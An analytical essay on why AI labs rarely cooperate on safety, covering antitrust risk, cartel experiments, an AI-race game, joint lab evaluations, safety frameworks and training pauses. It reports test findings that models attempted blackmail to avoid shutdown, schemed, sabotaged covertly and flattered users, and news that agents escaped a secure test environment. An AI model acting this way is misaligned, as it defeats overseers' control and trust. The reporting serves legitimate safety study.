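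Without leniency, the expected fine deterred people more than the size of the fine did, but with leniency the size mattered more. A large fine then deterred cartels strongly even when the authority never detected any by itself, which fear of betrayal can explain and fear of detection cannot. Large fines also had a smaller effect when there was neither leniency nor detection, which the theory did not predict. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that the fine may have reminded people that cartels were illegal.

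The payoffs make the fear of betrayal understandable. A successful cartel gave each member 80 extra points a round, or about 530 over an average match. A fine of 1,000 points exceeded that gain, while a fine of 200 was less than half of it.

Legal risk may therefore add to the labs' mistrust of one another. If a partner can break its promise by reporting the agreement to the authorities, the loss from a broken promise, *h*, includes a legal penalty. An antitrust exemption would then reduce some of the mistrust as well as the legal risk. This applies best to secret agreements, because a publicly announced safety pact would leave partners little to reveal.

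Participants in the experiment also appeared unable to keep prices high unless they talked, although in theory a pair could have kept them at 9 without communicating. Doing so for a whole match would earn each member 1,200 points on average, while undercutting once and then competing at a price of 3 would earn about 863. If labs also struggle to cooperate without talking, they might fail to pace together even under conditions in which Fudenberg and Koh find pacing stable. Executives can at least make public statements, which the participants could not.

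A companion experiment, *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008), compared antitrust enforcement with having no rules. Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels, but the remaining cartels charged so much more that the average price rose. Members punished partners who undercut them by reporting the cartel, even though they had to pay a fine themselves, so the law gave them a way to enforce their agreement.

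Leniency reduced the number of cartels further, and rewards for reporting brought prices down to the competitive level. After one member of a pair had undercut the other and reported the cartel under leniency, the pair almost never formed another.

Participants in both experiments could see the exact price their partner had charged, but labs in a joint pause would have only imperfect evidence of each other's progress. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, found that people cooperated less as information about their partner's behaviour became less accurate.

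In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had a computer reverse up to one in eight of the players' choices. Players could not tell whether a partner had meant to cheat, but they still cooperated often when cooperation paid well enough. The most successful players did not retaliate the first time a partner seemed to cheat, and many tried to cooperate again after punishing someone. This is a reason for labs not to rely on a threat to race forever after one violation, because a single mistaken report could end the pause.

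### An AI race with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had each participant play a technology company racing against one other company. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338, most of whom had completed the experiment.

In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company one step forward and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company furthest ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

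A company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that differed between groups.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Share of Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

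Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no such difference. They added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first two groups behaved, and people in it chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices.

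The higher risk may have made no difference because the rules kept the race so close that a little unsafe play could raise a player's expected earnings at either risk level. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays Safe. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step, with a setback risk of 6.7 percent if the maximum is 60 percent, or 10 percent if it is 90 percent. The player's expected earnings are about 103 and 99 points respectively, compared with 59 for always playing Safe.

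The strongest pattern was that people responded to their opponents. In one analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe and held an average position had about 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. But part of this difference may arise because some pairs were more aggressive throughout. The analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance allows for such differences and gives a figure of about 1.3, which narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

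The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. In some versions of the analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but in a simpler version they chose it slightly more often. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these results as exploratory and caution against interpreting them as cause and effect.

The experiment supports the idea that rivalry encourages risk-taking, but it cannot separate the effects of competitive pressure and mistrust. Players could not make promises that might be broken, and each could see everything the other had done. The danger also fell only on companies that won or tied, whereas a disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's models ruins both firms. People might take fewer risks if they shared the danger. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, commitments, liability or a coordinated slowdown.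 Letting players agree to slow down, but fining them if they did, would also test the legal explanation.

Running such variations with language models instead of people would be cheap, but *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading models adopt more extreme policies than people do. The paper used the same game and extended it to more than two companies.

### Which values describe today's labs

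The models and experiments do not measure the payoffs that real AI labs face. Economists choose the values of α, β, *g* and λ when they work out an example, and experimenters decide how many points each choice earns. An experiment can show how people respond to given incentives, but not whether OpenAI or Anthropic faces those incentives.

The conclusion is very sensitive to these values. Amodei estimates a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes very badly. If that meant a disaster that would end the industry, and the risk were spread evenly over ten years, the danger would be about 2.9 percent a year. With α − β = 0.10, pacing could be stable at *g* = 0.8, where the lower cutoff is 2 percent, but not at *g* = 0.5, where it is 5 percent. If the risk were spread over twenty years, it would be 1.4 percent a year, and the firms would race at either value of *g*.

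A researcher might be able to estimate α and β from how a lab's revenue changes when it or a rival releases a better model. Measuring λ is much harder because no such disaster has happened. Estimating *g* requires comparing progress in safety with progress in capability, and there is no agreed unit for that comparison.

The models also leave out features of the industry that could change the result. There are more than two frontier labs, and they differ in ability and in how dangerous they think AI is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another race model, also has two identical players and treats the speed of safety learning as fixed. But labs can speed up that learning by spending more on safety research or by sharing what they find. If joint research raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.8, the danger needed to make pacing worthwhile would fall from 5 percent to 2 percent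 a year. Low-risk cooperation that antitrust law probably allows could therefore make it easier for labs to slow down without an agreement.

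## What the labs have done together

The table lists the main public cases of labs working together on safety since 2023, with a rough grade for antitrust risk and competitive cost. Competitive cost is low if a lab reveals little that a rival could use, moderate if it shows a rival its flaws or methods, and high if it delays a product or gives up sales.

| Date | Joint work | Main target | Legal risk | Competitive cost | Outcome |
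|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Researchers at three labs and several non-profits write a paper on safety testing | Dangerous capabilities | Very low | Low | Published |
| July 2023 | Four companies found the Frontier Model Forum | Safety in general | Low | Low | Still running, now with six members |
| March 2025 | The Forum's members agree to share information | Mostly attackers and misuse | Low | Low to moderate | Still running, results mostly private |
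| June to August 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models | The labs' own models | Low | Moderate | Results published, no known second round |
| July 2025 | Researchers at four labs write a paper on monitoring AI reasoning | The labs' own models | Very low | Low | Published |
| April 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about distillation | Outside copiers | Low, though the labs were unsure | Low | Under way, results private |
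| August 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and others sign a letter on cyber defence | Attackers | Very low | Very low | Published |
| 2 December 2026 | Eight technology companies support faster encryption upgrades | Attackers | Very low | Very low | Published |
| 5 December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic issue a statement on cryptographic weaknesses | Attackers | Low to moderate | Low | Published, and both labs sped up their own upgrades |

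The table leaves out the talks that three labs held in September 2026 about the pace of development. It also leaves out promises to governments, because a company can keep those without working with a rival. For example, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that month. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

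No case in the table has a high grade in either column, and the kinds of cooperation that are missing fit both explanations. The labs are not known to have agreed to limit new models to trusted partners to prevent distillation. The legal explanation predicts this, because such an agreement would be legally risky even though the labs would lose little ground to each other. There is also no public record of labs exchanging unpublished methods for making models behave as intended. Sharing those methods carries less legal risk but could give away a product advantage, so the rivalry explanation predicts that labs would not do it.

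Some joint work never becomes public, because outsiders hear of it only if someone chooses to mention it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* mentions that the Forum helped to notify researchers at other firms about jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) that Anthropic had found. Outsiders rarely hear of projects that labs considered and dropped, which would be the best evidence of what stops labs from working together.

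### Joint papers and shared funding

In May 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several non-profits proposed a framework for testing models for serious dangers. Fortune (2023) wrote that it could become the basis for an industry-wide effort. In a July 2025 paper, more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta warned that developers could lose the ability to monitor how models reason (FoxxeLabs, *Cross-Industry AI Safety Coalition Warns of Shrinking Window for AI Reasoning Oversight*).

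Papers like these are the easiest form of cooperation. Everyone gets the same information at the same time, so no lab gains an advantage, and publishing research does not restrict competition. The papers also don't commit the labs to anything, so a lab whose staff signed the 2025 warning can still adopt a training method that makes a model's reasoning harder to read.

The Forum has also allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations since 2023, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). Paying for research together carries little antitrust risk, reveals no product secrets and requires little trust in the other companies. If law and mistrust were the only obstacles, the labs could easily have spent far more this way. The published total is about a twentieth of the pay package that Meta used to hire one person from Apple. The labs may prefer to do safety research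 in-house, where they choose the topics and control the results, or they may expect little benefit from a common fund. An antitrust exemption would not change either of those reasons.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. They published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called this the first major exercise of its kind between labs.

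OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already on the market. Both labs relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. The models kept the safeguards they had learned in training, which some of the tests were meant to measure.

The table gives the main results. Those for Anthropic's tests come from *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of the company's report.

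| What the test measured | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the developer's instructions before the user's | OpenAI | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3. |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | OpenAI | The Claude models generally did worse than o3 and o4-mini. |
| Avoiding false answers | OpenAI | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions. o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but gave more false answers. |
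| Scheming (secretly working against instructions) | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering. |
| Helping with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than the other models to help with simulated requests about drugs, bioweapons and terrorism. |
| Sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) | Anthropic | All the models showed some. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 most often endorsed users' delusions. |
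| Blackmail to avoid being shut down | Anthropic | Every model attempted it in some scenarios. |
| Hidden sabotage | Anthropic | The Claude models succeeded more often, mainly because they were better at complex tasks in general. |

Anthropic used agents built on Claude to generate thousands of simulated conversations. Another agent carried out 50 open-ended investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long. Researchers also wrote fictional scenarios that gave a model a reason and an opportunity to do harm, for example by leaking documents.

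These tests are a poor basis for ranking the two companies. In OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions, human testers found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, which gave Claude an advantage. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to score the results, and most of its tests used a setup that may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models. Both labs used artificial situations, so the results do not show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

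Each lab let its main rival publish unflattering findings about products it was selling, but this was less damaging than it might seem. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August, so it could say alongside the results that its new model had already improved on several of the weaknesses.

Zeff (2025) reported in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* that OpenAI left GPT-5 out of the tests because it had not yet released the model. Either legal caution or rivalry could explain that choice. Leaving GPT-5 out also made the tests less useful, because a flaw is easier for a lab to fix before millions of people are using the model.

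Much of the testing would have been possible without a partnership, since OpenAI reached the Claude models through a public interface. It needed Anthropic's help mainly to relax the safeguards. A lab may also want permission to run such tests, because Anthropic's terms of service forbid using Claude to improve competing products.

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, told Zeff they wanted to cover more subjects and test future models, and hoped other labs would follow their example. More than a year later, neither company appears to have published a second round, and no other pair of frontier labs appears to have published a similar exercise.

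Antitrust law is a poor explanation for the lack of a second round of testing. The statutes did not change between the summers of 2025 and 2026, and consumers did not sue over the alleged slowdown pact until September 2026. The labs may have had less to gain from a second round. Anthropic released its test materials for anyone to use, and both companies have since let in outside assessors, who can look for flaws without working for a competitor. Growing rivalry is another possible reason, but neither lab has publicly said it turned down a repeat.

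### The dispute over access to Claude

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on 29 July 2025, while the two labs were preparing their results, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*. The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with its own models in coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had also used its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of its terms of service. OpenAI replied that it used the access for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements, Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy*.

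The OpenAI team that lost access had not run the joint tests, and Zaremba told Zeff that the loss of access was unrelated to them. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and the two labs published their joint results four weeks later.

The dispute was about a contract, so antitrust law had little to do with it. But it shows how hard it is to separate safety testing from competition. Testing how Claude handles dangerous requests can help OpenAI make its next model safer, and can also help make that model more attractive to Claude's customers. Anthropic cannot tell from the questions alone which purpose they serve.

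This possibility adds to the mistrust term, (1 − *t*)*h*, in the rule for joining a project. Here the risk was small enough to manage. Anthropic believed that OpenAI had broken a promise, but it restricted OpenAI's commercial use of Claude and kept the safety work going. Safety work would have been harder to separate from commercial use if it had involved an unreleased model, because just learning how good the model is would help a rival.

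### The Forum's information-sharing agreement

The Forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to set up information-sharing, but its members did not sign an agreement until March 2025. Their experts and lawyers spent about a year deciding what the companies could share and arranging legal protection.

The agreement lets members share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as hackers who try to gain access to a model; and evidence of dangerous capabilities, including skill at developing biological weapons or acting autonomously. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for this information, all related to safety or security. For example, a company may use a rival's report to improve its own safeguards or safety tests, but not to improve its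 product in other ways.

By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In May it reported that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gave no figures or detailed examples. The full agreement is not public, as an online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out, so outsiders cannot tell what happens to a member that uses a rival's information for its own products.

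The long preparation suggests that legal risk can delay a project and narrow its scope without stopping it. But the lawyers were also protecting the companies' intellectual property, which could also explain the narrow scope. The Forum acknowledges both concerns, warning that sharing loses its value quickly if companies fear "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability".

The agreement is also limited to Forum members. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside it, starting with other frontier labs, and in May it was still working on this. Until it succeeds, SpaceXAI will not receive these warnings through the Forum, even if a jailbreak also works on its models.

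### Sharing information about distillation

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to help each other detect distillation by Chinese competitors, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Meserole's testimony cites all three companies' February accounts of the problem.

The companies went ahead although they were unsure what the law allowed. In June, Meserole told Congress that companies needed clear guidance on what security information they could share under antitrust and export control law, and that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation.

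This is the best public evidence for the legal explanation. All three labs lose money when someone copies their models, and information about the copiers reveals little about a lab's own plans. Competitive pressure and mistrust should therefore have been weak obstacles, yet the labs remained cautious. They were also slow to start. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, more than a year before Bloomberg's report. Legal caution may explain some of that delay, although the labs also had more reason to act as the copying grew.

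Legal uncertainty limited even this work, though it didn't prevent it. With clear guidance, the labs might share more account details or share them sooner.

### The statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect new US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

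The statement followed a week of confusion. On 30 November, Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on some of those new standards, though independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA) called for faster encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Microsoft, supported the call in a joint statement (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Nobody said which encryption was at risk. People speculated online that attackers would soon be able to break into banks (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*), and the prices of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged.

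Both labs stood to gain from a common message. If only one had offered reassurance, people would have wondered what the other knew. The labs also used the statement to argue against limits on cryptographic research by US AI companies, which would hurt them both. Neither had to give up an advantage, since they had made their discoveries separately and did not say they had exchanged methods.

Of the cases in the table, this one still comes closest to two rivals jointly holding something back. Both labs are withholding their methods and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If they had agreed with each other to limit their products this way, a plaintiff could call the agreement a restriction on output. The statement mentions no such agreement, and the plaintiff would also have to show that it harmed competition.

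The government's involvement makes a federal antitrust case unlikely, but it would not be a reliable defence against a private lawsuit. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that informal approval by officials could not protect oil companies that had conspired to raise prices. The labs went ahead without an antitrust exemption, which suggests they will accept a small legal risk when they have an urgent shared interest and the government wants them to cooperate.

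### Cooperation after the guidelines' withdrawal

The Forum's agreement, the mutual tests and the exchange on distillation all came after the US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024. The agreement is the weakest evidence that labs will cooperate without such guidance. Forum members signed it three months after the withdrawal but had been preparing it for about a year, so they may have settled the main legal questions while the guidelines were still in force. The mutual tests are better evidence because they began about six months after the withdrawal, and no similar exercise is known from the years when the guidelines applied.

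But the projects that went ahead may be those that legal uncertainty was least likely to stop. Suppose two projects each have a benefit of 10 for a lab, a drawback of 3 from competition and a drawback of 2 from mistrust. The legal drawback is 1 for the first project and 4 for the second, and the withdrawal of the guidelines doubles these to 2 and 8. The lab would still gain from the first project but would now lose from the second.

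| Project | Total cost before | Total cost after | Does the lab join after the withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cost rises from 1 to 2 | 6 | 7 | Yes |
| Legal cost rises from 4 to 8 | 9 | 13 | No |

An outsider would see a low-risk project go ahead and might conclude that withdrawing the official guidelines made no difference, because a riskier project that the labs gave up would leave no public trace. The mutual tests therefore show that labs will do low-risk work without guidelines, but not how many riskier projects they gave up. Growing concern about copying may also have offset some of the added legal risk.

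### Outside threats and the labs' own failures

Five of the nine cases in the table mainly concern outsiders who attack, misuse or copy models, or who could exploit weak encryption. Only the mutual tests were designed to let a rival look for faults in a lab's own products. Work against outside threats has also involved more companies than the mutual tests, and the Forum has made it permanent.

OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed criticism of each other's named models, whereas the Forum has released only general descriptions of what its members share. Jailbreaks involve both an attacker and a flaw in the model, so a lab that reports one may be admitting a weakness of its own. The admission does it little harm if its rivals' models have the same weakness.

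The labs' response to the Hugging Face attack fits the expected pattern better, because they spoke together about the threat from attackers while OpenAI dealt publicly with its own failure alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed a letter predicting that people would use AI for more, and more complicated, cyberattacks. The same week, OpenAI published its own report on the attack, acknowledging that it could have reacted sooner. The labs may have discussed this failure in private, but no joint review of it is public.

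The Forum's agreement has no separate category for accidents inside a lab. If an agent escaped its test environment, a member might be able to report it as a dangerous capability, because that category includes autonomy. But the Forum argues that voluntary sharing suits near misses better than mandatory reporting. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange triggers a duty to report to regulators.

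Both explanations predict that labs will cooperate more against outsiders than on their own failures. A report about a lab's own failure could help someone sue the lab and give a competitor material for a sales pitch, while a report about a hacker is unlikely to do either. The Forum's early briefings avoided this problem because they dealt with findings that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published.

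The mutual tests are an exception, and they are evidence that fear of lawsuits is not a decisive obstacle. The day before the labs published their results, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given their son advice that helped him take his own life. OpenAI still went ahead with publication, and Anthropic reported that OpenAI's models sometimes endorsed users' delusions and helped with dangerous requests. By then, withdrawing might have looked worse than publishing, and Anthropic could have released its half alone. But OpenAI already had reason to expect lawsuits over its products when it agreed to let a competitor look for such faults.

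## What labs do alone, where no agreement is involved

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so it cannot explain why a lab doesn't take a safety step it could take alone, though fear of damages suits still could. The lab also has no partner to mistrust, so the rule for joining a project reduces to *B* > *c*, where *B* is the benefit of the step and *c* is the business the lab would lose by taking it.

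The benefit of a safety measure and the competitive loss from it both change when a lab acts alone. Suppose a joint pause would give a lab a benefit of 10 and a competitive loss of 3. Pausing alone would give it a benefit of only 4, because rivals' models would remain dangerous, and a loss of 9. The lab would not pause alone, but it would join the others if legal risk and mistrust together reduced the value of the joint pause by less than 7. Its refusal to act alone is evidence of competitive pressure, but antitrust law could still be preventing the joint pause.

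### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a framework that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards required for each. All three have linked some of their safeguards to what other developers do.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, writing that if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Fortune (2025) reported that critics attacked the clause when it appeared.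 Because OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, outsiders should be able to see whether it ever uses the clause.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem", because one developer's precautions do much less good if others do not take them. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of that month added that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The April 2026 edition still warns that the social value of some safeguards is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied".

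Anthropic made the largest change. From 2023 it promised not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and it repeated the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would have to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. A footnote added in 2024 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards.

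On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. An executive told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

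Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
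| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay if necessary |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak or unknown safeguards. In that case Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing but does not promise to.

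The commitments may soon matter. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on the models it expects to build, not its current ones. But the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor was about to catch up. It could more easily get evidence about competitors' safeguards, if they let outsiders check them.

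These clauses are written evidence that rivals' behaviour limits what labs will promise by themselves. Anthropic's policy does not mention antitrust law as a reason. Lost business is only part of the explanation. Google DeepMind argues that acting alone brings little safety, which makes *B* small. Anthropic combines this with the competitive argument that if careful developers paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic also acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, so it gave up its promise because of a forecast, which a company would have had reason to believe if it found the promise inconvenient.

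### Longer waits for everyone than for one lab

A better test is to compare what one company recommends for the whole industry with what it does alone. In November 2026, Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic itself will try waiting 14 days.

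Antitrust law cannot explain the difference, because Anthropic could wait 90 days on its own. Its view of the danger is the same in both cases, but its rivals wait in only one of them, which suggests competition accounts for much of the gap. A longer wait may also improve safety more if every lab observes it, and Amodei describes the 14 days as a first step, so the company may extend the wait after the trial.

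Anthropic's scaling policy contains a similar gap. The company expects to meet the standards it recommends to others for models that can assist in making known chemical and biological weapons, and for misaligned models in sensitive roles. For models that automate research, it recommends security at roughly the second highest of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, and wants developers to show that even a malicious chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

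Anthropic's own plan for such models includes security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, alignment tests and outside review, but it does not guarantee that level of safety. The reason could plausibly be inability rather than competition. The company describes some of the security work as "moonshot" research, so it may not yet know how to meet the standard, however much it spends.

### Pauses and withheld models

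Labs have also limited the release of models without an agreement. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability and gave access to selected organisations that could use it to find and repair software flaws. By acting alone, Anthropic avoided the antitrust risk of a joint restriction.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had "critical" cyber capabilities, and it paused some of the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Eleven days later it announced a wider slowdown, and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* it cited the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face attack.

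OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while smaller runs continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that in September the company paused training a second time because agents had again escaped a secure test environment despite the new precautions.

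One of the new precautions, monitoring, continually uses extra computing power. OpenAI estimated the amount at about 20 percent of what the monitored work itself needs, according to Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

In November, Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Nolan reported that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, many of whom had been building its models.

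These cases show that a single lab will sometimes delay despite competition. Each lab judged that the benefit of a short pause (*B*) outweighed its disadvantages (*c*). But six weeks is less than a quarter of the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week pause uses up half of the lead, and a six-month pause would put the lab three months behind. A lab's willingness to pause for a few weeks is therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept a long pause.

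### Commercial reasons for restraint

Restraint can also help a business. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the company announced the delay, according to Nolan. Investors may have liked the caution, or expected the company to lose little by it. However, rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the delay. The company also had a new product to sell during the delay, since it had published the safety documentation for Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

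Reputation gives a lab another reason to hold back. Days before Anthropic's stock-market debut on 19 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. On the day of the debut, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Safety practices also attract staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. Those companies then usually become more interested in the practice, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top".

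Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that this is a worthwhile trade-off. An applicant may praise a safety practice just to fit in, which misleads other companies about why people chose Anthropic. The strategy also works best for a leading company, and staying in the lead pushes the others to develop faster. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but adds that sometimes it does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its choice.

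OpenAI's motives are just as hard to establish. Online sceptics quoted by Liu suggested that a lab could use a safety pause as an excuse for a disappointing training run, because outsiders cannot tell which is the real reason. Investors were already unhappy that OpenAI's quarterly revenue had grown only 18 percent, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. Pressure to catch up gives OpenAI a stronger reason not to pause, but also more use for an excuse if a training run disappoints. Legal pressure may have contributed too, since 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack on 3 August. If so, fear of lawsuits encouraged a safety measure, although it is often said to prevent such measures.

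Why labs cooperate so little depends less on their motives for restraint than on how much they lose by it (*c*). When restraint attracts customers, staff or investors, *c* is low, and competition does little to discourage it. But part of this gain comes from looking more careful than other labs, and would shrink if every lab held back together. A lab that gains from pausing alone may therefore not want a joint pause.

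### Outside assessors as go-betweens

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors work inside their companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, works with both. *An update on independent evaluators* sets out Anthropic's terms, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out OpenAI's. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and its scaling policy has separate terms for the people who review them.

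| Arrangement | Access | What the lab can withhold or delay |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff have access similar to an employee's. | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Each works within an agreed scope. | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. |
| Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | They see the report with few or no redactions. | They may not reveal confidential details, such as a model's design, cost or size. |

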